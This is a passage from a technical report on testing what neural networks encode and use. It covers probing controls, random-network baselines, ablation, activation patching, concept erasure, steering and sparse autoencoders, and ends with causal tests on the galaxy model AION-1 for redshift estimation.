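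Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. This makes the control task a different kind of problem, which a probe that only memorises solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with a selectivity of 19.8, the lowest of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggest that it is the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

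Image researchers can't directly copy Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns random labels to words, because words recur but most galaxies appear only once in a dataset. If every galaxy gets a random mass, no probe can predict the masses of new galaxies. A held-out score near zero therefore doesn't show that the probe is weak, though a score well above zero would point to a mistake in the analysis. A control task of this kind needs something that recurs, such as several images of the same galaxy or frames from the same video.

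Shuffling labels among examples with similar values of a known confounder can test whether a probe relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an intermediate state of a language model into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test this, the researchers refitted each probe after shuffling the labels only among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful information. The real probes beat these control probes in all 50 cases in the main comparison, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An astronomer could similarly shuffle masses among galaxies at similar redshifts. If a probe did no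 better with the real masses than with the shuffled ones, it would have been using redshift.

### What was already there before training

A pixel baseline measures how well a probe can predict the physical variable from the input alone. Running the same probe on an untrained network also includes the effects of the architecture, such as comparing neighbouring pixels or averaging over regions. Both can score surprisingly high, so a trained network's score means little without them for comparison.

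One random network isn't enough, because random networks differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on B of them and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.0099.

The paper applies this test to the language model BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review is positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. In another experiment, probes on the language model Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the initial list of numbers that represents each word reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the numbers passed through layers with random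 weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the final layers. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the input, though training added something.

If a probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, the information may still be present, but the result gives no evidence that training the layers between the input and the probe put it there. Beating a random network is also fairly easy. For claims about physics, a network trained on non-physical motion is a stricter control.

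Researchers also have to decide how to randomize a network's weights. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, an early image classifier. This destroys what the filters had learned but keeps the overall spread of the weights. Zhang and Wu instead drew new weights between −0.1 and 0.1. In their random network, 12.8% of units passed the test for number selectivity, compared with 9.6% in the trained one.

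Zhang and Wu took this as proof that the test was flawed. In a longer paper the following year, the AlexNet group argued instead that number selectivity is real and that random wiring is enough to produce it. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) summarises that paper. Some units in the early layers become more active as dots are added and others less active, and random combinations of the two can peak at a particular number. The untrained network could also compare numbers when the dots' total area or size pointed to the wrong answer.

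Both sides agree on what matters here: number-selective units are no evidence that the network learned about number from photographs.

### When count and proportion conflict

Training may still have improved how the network represents number in a way that these tests miss. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a harder test in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. In the usual test, a linear classifier used AlexNet's activations for two pictures to choose the one with more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with an untrained AlexNet and 85.4% with one trained to classify photographs, so training made almost no difference on this test.

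The harder test comes from research on children. The classifier has to choose which of two pictures of black and white dots has the higher proportion of white dots. Suppose one picture has 3 white dots out of 4 and the other has 6 out of 12. The first has the higher proportion (75% against 50%), but the second has more white dots. On conflicting pairs like this one, the untrained network scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing, and the trained network scored 60.6%.

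The table gives the results for AlexNet after different kinds of training. In 80% of the test pairs, the picture with the higher proportion also had more white dots, so the last column is a weighted average.

| Training | Count agrees | Count conflicts | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 49.9 | 71.5 |
| Labelled photographs | 78.9 | 60.6 | 75.2 |
| Photographs, self-supervised | 82.8 | 61.6 | 78.6 |
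| Computer-generated patterns, self-supervised | 82.9 | 59.6 | 78.2 |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | 54.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Random noise, self-supervised | 52.3 | 72.5 | 56.4 |

A classifier that used only the number of white dots would score 100% when count agrees with proportion and 0% when it conflicts, while one that used only proportion should do no worse on conflicting pairs. The difference between the two columns is a rough measure of how much the classifier relies on count. It falls from 27 points without training to 18 after training on labelled photographs, so the trained network separates proportion from count better, but not completely. This difference is mostly not visible in the score for all pairs, because conflicting pairs are a small share of the test.

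The bottom row shows why both columns are needed. The network trained on random noise scores highest on conflicting pairs but close to chance on the others. A classifier that always chose the picture with fewer white dots would score 100% on conflicting pairs without using proportion. Cho and colleagues say the source of this exception is unclear, and they don't treat it as good evidence of number sense.

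The network with shuffled labels was trained on the same photographs with the same procedure, but its labels had no connection with what the photographs showed. It did worse overall than the untrained network, so changing a network's weights is not enough to improve it, even when the training images are photographs. The self-supervised networks trained on photographs or computer-generated patterns did well without any labels, unlike the one trained on random noise.

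The untrained network does contain information about proportion, despite the 49.9% result. A linear probe sorted pictures into seven ranges of proportion with 69.2% accuracy using the untrained network and 82.9% using the trained one. Training mainly made proportion easier to separate from count.

Training improved scores on conflicting pairs in all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues tested, often by much more than in AlexNet. ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, went from 49.9% to 82.4%, and a vision transformer went from 61.9% to 95.0%. For most architectures, they tested only one trained and one untrained network on 160 conflicting pairs, so each score is uncertain by about four points. That uncertainty could account for the smallest gain, from 58.8% to 61.3%, but not for most of the others.

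Training may also matter more for photographs than for dots, because the network first has to separate the objects from the background. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* suggests this is why trained and untrained versions of AlexNet differed on real scenes.

### Stellar masses from a network trained on fractals

*Self-supervised Synthetic Pretraining for Inference of Stellar Mass Embedded in Dense Gas*, the fractal study mentioned at the start of this report, relied on an untrained control. The study trained a vision transformer on one million fractal pictures, froze it, and gave it maps of gas density and motion from simulations of forming stars. To predict a star's mass, it took a weighted average of the masses from the five training maps with the most similar activations. The R² was 0.81 with rescaled activations and 0.80 without rescaling. A smaller network trained directly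 on the simulations also scored 0.80.

The fractals contain no stars or gas, so the network can't have learned about stellar mass from them. It learned to describe shapes and textures, and the connection to mass came from 24,000 maps with known masses. Mass can be decoded from the activations, but it shows only a weak trend along their two main directions.

With random weights, the same method scored an R² of −0.58, which makes the benefit of training look very large. This figure is inconsistent with the typical error of 0.52 reported beside it. The pretrained network's R² of 0.80 and typical error of 0.089 imply that the masses have a spread of about 0.20 on the scale used, so an error of 0.52 corresponds to an R² of about −5.8. Both values are worse than the R² of about −0.2 expected from averaging the masses of five maps chosen at random. A lack of information can't explain a result that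 bad, so this way of reading the random network must have failed somehow. A ridge probe on the random network would be a fairer control, as would finding the five most similar maps from the pixels alone.

The 32,000 snapshots follow stars as they grow, so snapshots of one star taken close together in time probably look alike and have similar masses. The study gives the sizes of the training and test sets but not whether all snapshots of a star were kept in the same set. If they weren't, the method could also succeed by recognising the star. Hewitt and Liang's control task would suit this case, because stars recur in the data as words do. Each star would get a random mass, shared by all its snapshots, and a good score on these masses would show that the method recognises individual stars.

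### Nameable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders need the same controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each feature based on examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature.

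In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, though in the smaller models the random versions scored lower. A clear description that predicts when a feature fires is therefore no evidence that the feature reflects anything learned. The test does measure something, since scores were near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers every time it appeared.

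In the random models, however, the features tended to fire on one or a few words at every depth, while in the trained models they covered a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and that a random network largely preserves this structure for the autoencoder to find. They contrast this with earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't necessarily correspond to rare items in the input.

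It is unclear which of these cases galaxy images resemble. A feature for bright stars or image faults might well appear in a random network, since those stand out in the pixels, but a feature for spiral arms seems less likely to appear. Training a second autoencoder on a copy of the galaxy network with random weights would help answer this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). However, one restricted version was only partly random, because training could turn its directions up to 37 degrees from their random starting values (a cosine of 0.8).

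Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

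## How is it tested whether a network uses what it encodes?

Suppose a network with two units predicts a galaxy's brightness. Unit 1 holds the galaxy's mass, unit 2 holds a noisy copy of it, and the output is twice the value of unit 1. Here are four galaxies, with masses given relative to their average.

| Galaxy | Mass | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | −2 | −6 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
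| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A linear probe can decode mass from both units, with an R² of 1 on unit 1 and 0.83 on unit 2. But holding unit 2 at its average of 0 changes none of the outputs, while holding unit 1 at 0 gives every galaxy the same output. The network therefore uses only the copy of mass in unit 1. To discover this, researchers have to change something, either in the picture or inside the network, and observe the output.

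### Changing one thing in the picture

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with one variable changed and everything else kept the same. Researchers run the network on both images and check whether the output changes as expected.

It is hard to change only one physical variable in an image. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a galaxy at twice the distance looks a quarter as bright and half as wide. Dimming the galaxy without shrinking it depicts a less luminous galaxy at the same distance, so any change in the output is a response to luminosity rather than distance. Mass is even harder to change alone, because a heavier galaxy that gives off the same light needs older stars, which also change its colour. Careless edits can also leave unnatural pixels, and the network may respond to those.

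Even a perfect edit doesn't show where in the network the information is. In the two-unit network, a heavier galaxy raises both units and the output. This shows that the output depends on mass, but not which unit's copy of the mass it depends on.

### Removing part of the network

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the network runs. Researchers record the normal output, replace the component's activations with something uninformative, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the output gets. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activations over many pictures, or its activations for a different picture.

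These choices can have very different effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them all on one scale, using language models and pairs of true and false statements. For a matched pair of inputs, let m be the midpoint of a unit's two values, Δ the partner's value minus the unit's own value, and v the replacement. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a unit's value is 12 for a heavy galaxy and 8 for a matching light one, and its average over all pictures is 10.4. A dose of 1 leaves the pair's values unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between them, and a dose of −1 swaps them.

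| Replacement | Dose for the heavy galaxy | Dose for the light galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The other galaxy's value | −1 | −1 |
| Average (10.4) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Zero | −5 | 5 |

Setting this unit to zero gives later layers the signal of an extremely light galaxy, which reverses the signal for the heavy galaxy and exaggerates it for the light one. Setting the unit to its average value is much closer to neutral here, although the average can also be a value that no real picture produces.

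The output may also get worse just because the activations changed, whatever information they held. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, another way of passing information between patches. They replaced each block's output with its average. As a control, they shuffled the values of the resulting change among the units and applied it at the same place, so it was equally large but no longer matched what the block had computed.

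In the smallest MambaVision, removing one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 photographs by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled change, used as a control, lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference between the two ran from −0.044 to 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the control can detect lost information when the loss matters. Without such a control, researchers could mistake a block where any disturbance lowers accuracy for one that performs an important computation.

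### Backup copies and counterweights

An ablation can also have no effect even though the network uses what was removed, because another part can do the same job. If the two-unit network instead output "heavy" whenever either unit was positive, removing one unit would not change its answer for galaxy D, but removing both would. Networks often have this kind of redundancy. In the MambaVision networks, Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks jointly computed.

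Later layers can also make up for a missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed a layer from a language model, later layers changed their contributions, which made the total effect of the removal much smaller.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this apparent repair. Suppose one component adds 4 to the output, and a later component always adds minus half of whatever the first one adds, so together they add 2. Removing the first component also brings the second's contribution to zero, so the output falls by 2 instead of 4. The later component follows the same rule as before, even though it seems to have repaired half the damage.

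Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the dose. If a component switched on only after the damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise as the dose increased. Of the 81 later components that the change could reach, 68 had contributions that reliably rose or fell with the dose, and 52 of those 68 opposed the original signal. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The researchers chose components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for a whole network. Nobody has repeated the test on image networks.

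Disabling one component can't show that a network doesn't use the information in it. For example, disabling the component of AION-1 from which spatial extent could best be decoded hardly affected the model's redshift predictions, but the model could still have been using a copy of that information elsewhere.

### Copying activations between pictures

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from another run. Researchers first run the network on a heavy galaxy and save the activations. They then run it on a light galaxy, insert the saved activations at one place, and check whether the output moves towards the answer for the heavy galaxy. To replace only the part along one direction d of length 1, they use

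h′ = h_light + [d · (h_heavy − h_light)] d,

where h_light and h_heavy are the two activation vectors.

Copying a component's activity from the heavy galaxy's run into the light galaxy's run tests sufficiency, or whether the component can produce the heavy answer when everything else comes from the light galaxy. Copying from the light run into the heavy run tests necessity. The two tests can give different results, for example when two units are both high for the heavy galaxy and low for the light one, and researchers copy only one of them.

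| Rule for answering "heavy" | Heavy unit copied into light run | Light unit copied into heavy run |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is high | Answer becomes "heavy" | Answer stays "heavy" |
| Both units are high | Answer stays "light" | Answer becomes "light" |

Each unit is sufficient but not necessary under the first rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the second. Both networks use both units, but someone who copied in only one direction would conclude that only one network does.

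The property being tested also depends on how the two pictures differ. If the heavy galaxy is also redder, the copied activations encode colour as well as mass.

### When an edit creates activations the network never produces

Every edit inside a network risks creating a combination of activations that no picture would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose the activations that pictures produce in two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One picture gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). An edit that keeps the first unit's activation from the first picture but takes the second unit's from the second picture gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc.

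Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5), where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. Inside the disc, a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 1.41, so this unit is always off for real pictures. At (1, 1) its value is 0.5. If it pushes the output towards "heavy", the patch will seem to confirm that the network uses the two earlier units to recognise heavy galaxies, even though this effect never occurs with a real picture.

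Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods shift activations from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups' activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping activations along learned directions. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim being tested, and a normal-looking output doesn't rule out that the intervention worked through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

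One remedy is to keep the altered activations within the shape that natural activations form. If a network encodes a ball's direction as a circle, a straight line between opposite directions passes through the centre, where no direction is encoded. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving along the curve instead. This requires knowing the curve, which is easier for a ball's direction than for the many correlated properties of a galaxy.

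### Erasing a variable

Concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen variable. Deleting the probe direction isn't enough, because the variable may also be encoded elsewhere. In the original two-unit network, the best probe for mass uses only unit 1, so deleting its direction leaves the copy of mass in unit 2.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the smallest change that erases all the linear information:

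r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where x is the activation vector and μ its average. W rescales the activations so that they have the same spread in every direction and no correlations. P keeps only the part that correlates with the variable, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from the original activations.

For a single variable, such as mass, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c [w · (x − μ)]/(w · c),

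where w contains the weights of a linear probe fitted without a penalty and c contains each unit's covariance with the variable. In the two-unit network, w is (1, 0) and c is (5, 5). Galaxy D therefore changes from (3, 4) to (3, 4) − (5, 5) × 3/5 = (0, 1). The four galaxies become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 1), and neither unit correlates with mass any longer.

Unit 2 still shows whether a galaxy's mass is far from the average (A and D) or close to it (B and C). A later layer could use this, because networks aren't limited to linear operations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes more generally that a nonlinear predictor may still recover a variable after linear erasure.

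Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by erasing it, letting the network continue, and comparing the drop in performance with that from erasing the same number of random directions. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech in language models, erasing the information at every layer in turn and recalculating the erasure formula each time, because each erasure changes the activations in later layers. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, probably by destroying other useful information, so the size of the effect depends on how precisely the method erases the variable.

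The layer where erasing information does the most damage can also differ from the layers where probes detect it best. In the language model BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes for it work best in earlier layers.

The main difficulty with physical variables is that they correlate. Erasing mass from AstroPT would also remove much of the information about luminosity, since the probe directions for the two are nearly parallel. If the redrawn patches then got worse, the missing luminosity information could be the cause. Erasing only the part of mass that doesn't correlate with luminosity would be a more specific test.

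### Pushing along a direction

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations and measure how the output changes. The target quantity should change more as the multiple grows, while other quantities stay about the same and the output remains realistic. Steering equally far along other directions shouldn't have the same effect, which is why Kneifl and colleagues also steered their video generators in the opposite direction.

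The direction can come from a probe or from the difference between the network's average activations on two groups of inputs. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) used the second method on Walrus, a network trained to predict how simulated fluids and other physical systems change over time. They subtracted its average activations for smooth flows from its average activations for flows with vortices, and used the difference as a "vortex" direction.

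Subtracting this direction removed vortices from the predictions. That alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change at each step, and an edit that suppressed all changes would also leave the flow smooth. Fear and colleagues therefore also tried adding the direction, and vortices appeared in flows that had been smooth. They found similar directions for diffusion and for the speed at which a simulation unfolds.

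Within one type of flow, the vortex direction had separate values for every location, so it could partly be a map of where vortices usually form. The researchers also steered other physical systems with a version averaged over locations, so a fixed map is a less likely explanation for those results. But they leave open whether Walrus simulates a physically valid vortex or only makes the output look like one. Checking the steered predictions against the equations of fluid flow would help settle this.

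### Three studies of fluid flow

Modgil tested decodability, prominence and steerability on simulated two-dimensional flow, where energy and swirling can be calculated exactly. The studies were unusually strict because Modgil fixed the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code in advance, and a frozen script then opened each set of test data only once.

In the first two studies, the networks received each velocity field as a 64-by-64 image with two channels, one for each velocity component. A small convolutional encoder reduced each image to 128 activations. The first study tested whether learning to predict the flow makes a network organise its activations around physical quantities. The main network was a JEPA, which, like V-JEPA, predicts activations rather than pixels.

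One comparison network was trained on non-physical motion, in which each wave in the starting field faded and shifted at its own rate without affecting the others. Another was trained without motion, to give similar activations to shifted, rotated and reflected copies of a single frame. The table gives the R² of linear probes on held-out flows.

| Quantity | Untrained | Real flow | Non-physical motion | Single frames |
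|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy (total strength of swirling) | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Palinstrophy (how sharply swirling varies) | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| Number of vortices | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Share of area dominated by rotation | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.673 |
| Energy lost to friction | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.191 |
| Viscosity, from two frames | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.522 | 0.699 |

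The network trained on real flow failed all three criteria it had to meet against the untrained control, and the verdict was "not supported". First, it had to gain at least 0.20, or half of the variation that the control left unexplained, on at least three of the first five quantities, including the area dominated by rotation. It did so for enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices, but gained only 0.051 on the area dominated by rotation. Second, its R² for viscosity had to be at least 0.6 and exceed the control's by 0.3, but it was slightly lower than the control's. Third, enstrophy had to be prominent, meaning that it had a correlation of at least 0.8 with one of the main directions found without labels. The correlation was 0.356, compared with 0.514 for the control.

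Without the requirement about rotation, the verdict would have been "partially supported", but the network trained on non-physical motion would have passed the same test. The comparison between the networks isn't perfectly fair, because the non-physical fields changed more slowly and were easier to predict. It still shows that a network can encode enstrophy very well without learning how real fluids move.

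The second study examined what makes enstrophy prominent. Modgil trained autoencoders, which compress a field and redraw it, with and without VICReg, an added training term that keeps activations varied and uncorrelated. Prominence in the table is the strongest correlation between enstrophy and any of the three directions that change least during a flow. (Enstrophy stays constant in the frictionless flows used for this test.)

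| What the autoencoder redraws | Prominence, plain | Prominence, with VICReg | R², plain | R², with VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.862 | 0.933 |
| Vorticity (local rotation) | 0.799 | 0.650 | 0.806 | 0.955 |

The untrained control had a prominence of 0.380. Plain autoencoders therefore make enstrophy prominent, as predicted, even though they redraw the present frame and never predict motion. The second prediction was that VICReg would lower prominence by at least 0.20 for both velocity and vorticity. It did so for velocity, but the drop for vorticity was only 0.149, so the prediction was judged "partially supported". VICReg made enstrophy less prominent but more decodable. It also made the redrawn fields about 25 times less accurate, which may account for some of the lost prominence.

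In earlier exploratory work, Modgil also shifted the activations of a future-frame prediction network along its enstrophy direction. A shift of two standard deviations changed the enstrophy of the predicted field by only about 1% to 5%. In two of three training runs, this change was within the range produced by shifts along random directions.

The third study began with 21 networks left over from the exploratory work. Spectral shape measures how energy is divided between large and small swirls. A direction fitted to predict it from the activations reached a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the redrawn field. An untrained encoder reached a correlation of 0.96, so predicting spectral shape required almost no learning.

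Modgil then built a network in which such a push should work. One branch passed on a detailed description of the field, and the other passed on only eight numbers. The network removed overall strength from the detailed branch, so strength could reach the output only through the eight numbers. Spectral shape could still travel through both branches, like the two copies of mass in the opening example. Pushing the eight numbers didn't control shape when a probe could read shape from the detailed branch with an R² of 0.97. After Modgil added distortion that lowered the R² to 0.61, pushing them did control shape. A plausible explanation is that the output uses whichever copy is more reliable.

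In the final test, Modgil looked for directions without using labels and required each to have a strong, steady and selective effect without spoiling the field. All eight trained networks had a direction that controlled overall strength. A direction for spectral shape worked in three of the five main networks, one short of the four required, and in none of the controls. The verdict was therefore again "partially supported". With five networks, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 15% to 95%.

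These results come from one simulator, one family of small networks and two-dimensional flow. Modgil doesn't claim that they carry over to three-dimensional fluids or larger networks. The results are still clear examples of a variable that is easy to decode but can't be controlled by shifting the network's activations along its probe direction.

### What causes a sparse feature, and what it changes

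Researchers can ask which parts of a picture activate a sparse autoencoder's feature and what changes when they alter the feature. They can't reliably answer either question from the patches where the feature is most active, because attention mixes information from across the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activation of each feature in CLIP back through the network to estimate how much each patch of the picture contributed. To test the estimates, they inserted patches into a blank picture in order of estimated contribution. This restored the feature's activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active.

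Han and colleagues inspected 100 features at each layer by hand. For about 14% of features at layer 22, and far fewer in early layers, the patches where the feature was most active were in different places from the patches that caused the activity. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. Someone who named such a feature from its most active patches would choose the wrong name. The insertion test also has a weakness, because a few patches on a blank background are unlike any ordinary photograph.

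Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied the second question by changing one feature in DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 and turning the edited activations back into a picture. If a feature has value z and direction w, multiplying it by γ changes the activations from h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Adding only this difference avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. In one example, the pictures that most activated a feature suggested that it might stand for pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white without changing its pose, which showed that the feature stood for pale tail feathers.

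Gu and colleagues tested whether these edits help in general by asking a language model which of two new pictures would activate a feature more. For bird photographs and DINOv3, the language model was right 73.0% of the time after seeing pictures with high and low activations, and 74.8% of the time when it also saw the edits. Accuracy was slightly higher with the edits in seven of eight such comparisons.

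The edits also changed features of individual patches in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, and features of the whole picture 87.0% of the time. Some of the failures may come from the separate network that draws the pictures. Even when its drawing visibly changes, that doesn't establish that DINOv3 uses the feature for anything. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) has a similar limit. It activates a feature while the image encoder processes a blank white picture, then has a language model describe the image based on the encoder's output.

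A feature can also match a known variable and have no effect when removed. Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrates this with artificial data. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on a small network with 22 known features and counted a known feature as found if some direction in the autoencoder had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches had no effect when removed, because the matching unit never switched on when the true feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of the 22 had this problem.

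An autoencoder unit can fail an ablation test for a property even when the absolute cosine between its direction and the property's is almost 1. Suppose a network stores dust along (1, 0) and glare along (−1, 0), and the autoencoder has one unit for (1, 0). If the sign is ignored, the unit matches both. But ReLU turns the unit's negative value for glare into zero, so removing the unit has no effect on pictures with glare, and it fails the ablation test. It still passes a steering test, because pushing the activations backwards along its direction adds glare.

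Correlation is also a poor guide to what removing a feature will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used linear probes to predict whether removing a feature from a language model would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. When removal had an effect, the probes predicted its direction correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases. This may be partly because the probes covered only the last word of the text, so they predicted no change for features active elsewhere. Predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each activation, had the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases. Researchers could use the same gradient calculation to choose which image features to test, since it needs only one extra pass through the network for each picture.

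## What did causal tests on a galaxy model show?

Zhang and colleagues combined most of these methods to study why AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift better from its image and catalogued brightness together than from the brightness alone.

In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained the network of that name on 39 kinds of data from five surveys, including images, spectra and catalogue values for more than 200 million objects. The network received part of the data on an object and was trained to predict another part. The quantities it learned to predict included a galaxy's redshift, its ellipticity and the radius containing half its light, but not the dust inside it, although the data did include a measure of dust in the Milky Way. Because AION-1 was trained on more than images and learned to predict redshift and size, the study can't show that a network would come to encode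 either from images alone.

Zhang and colleagues kept AION-1 frozen and trained a small network, called a readout, to predict redshift from its final activations. They call information "used" if it affects the readout's predictions. They trained the readout on 54,204 galaxies with known redshifts and tested it on 13,551 others. The test galaxies were new to the readout but probably not all new to AION-1, which was trained on the same data release. This overlap may make the accuracy look too good, but it matters less for comparing parts of the network.

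### Which galaxies gain from the image?

One readout used only photometry (a galaxy's total brightness in eight visible and infrared bands) and the measure of Milky Way dust. It reached an R² of 0.869. A second readout, which also used the image, reached 0.931, so adding the image removed nearly half of the remaining error.

Parker and colleagues reported a much larger gain, from 0.75 to 0.93, but their photometry had only four bands. The extra bands raised the score a lot without the image but hardly at all with it. The image and the infrared brightness therefore probably provide much of the same information, although the two studies used different samples.

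Zhang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its error was less than 5% of 1 plus the redshift. Both readouts were correct for 12,441 test galaxies, and only the readout with the image was correct for another 757. Those 757 tended to be dustier and to send less light into the narrow optical fibre that collects it for the spectrum. The table splits galaxies at the median of each property and shows how many percentage points the image added to the share of correct predictions.

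| | Less dust | More dust |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter within the fibre | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Fainter within the fibre | 4.7 | 7.8 |

The two effects are roughly additive, which suggests they are separate. But they explain only part of the pattern. A formula using both properties and three others ranked a random galaxy from the 757 above a random one from the 12,441 only 67% of the time.

### How much happens in the first block?

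AION-1's encoder has 12 blocks, each with an attention step followed by a small network. Linear probes for redshift did better with the image than without it, and most of this gap appeared in block 1. The gap in R² was 0.02 before the first block, 0.07 after it, and 0.09 at the end.

Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching. When they gave the model each galaxy's own photometry but another galaxy's image, R² fell to −0.13. Restoring only block 1's contribution from the normal run returned R² to 0.931. Conversely, inserting block 1's contribution from the wrong-image run into the normal run lowered R² to −0.11. No other block had either effect.

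The patching shows that the image's information travels through block 1's contribution, but it doesn't prove that block 1 does nearly all the computation. Block 1 processes the image first and later blocks work on what it passes along, so swapping its contribution largely swaps the image for them too. The probes are better evidence that much of the useful computation happens in block 1. Later blocks also matter, since inserting the wrong contribution at block 2 alone lowered R² to 0.892, which is 62% of the gain from images.

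The wrong image also left the predictions far worse than photometry alone would have. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* reports a similar failure in the other direction. When AION-1 received the right image with wrong brightness values in three bands, its error in estimating a fourth band was nine times as large as with the image alone. AION-1 evidently doesn't discount an input that contradicts the others. (That paper also changed AION-1's internal activations, so Zhang and colleagues' study isn't the only causal one of this model.)

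### Spatial extent is used, but no single head is needed for it

A galaxy can be faint within the fibre because it gives off little light or because its light is spread out. To isolate the second case, Zhang and colleagues compared the light inside the fibre with the galaxy's total light. More than 37% of the light falls inside the fibre in the most compact fifth of galaxies, compared with less than 16% in the most extended fifth.

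They then replaced every galaxy with the same small, round blob in one version of the images, and heavily blurred the originals in another. Both versions kept the total brightness in each band within the area that AION-1 processes, and the photometry stayed the same. The table gives the R² for redshift.

| Galaxies | Photometry only | Original image | Compact blob | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
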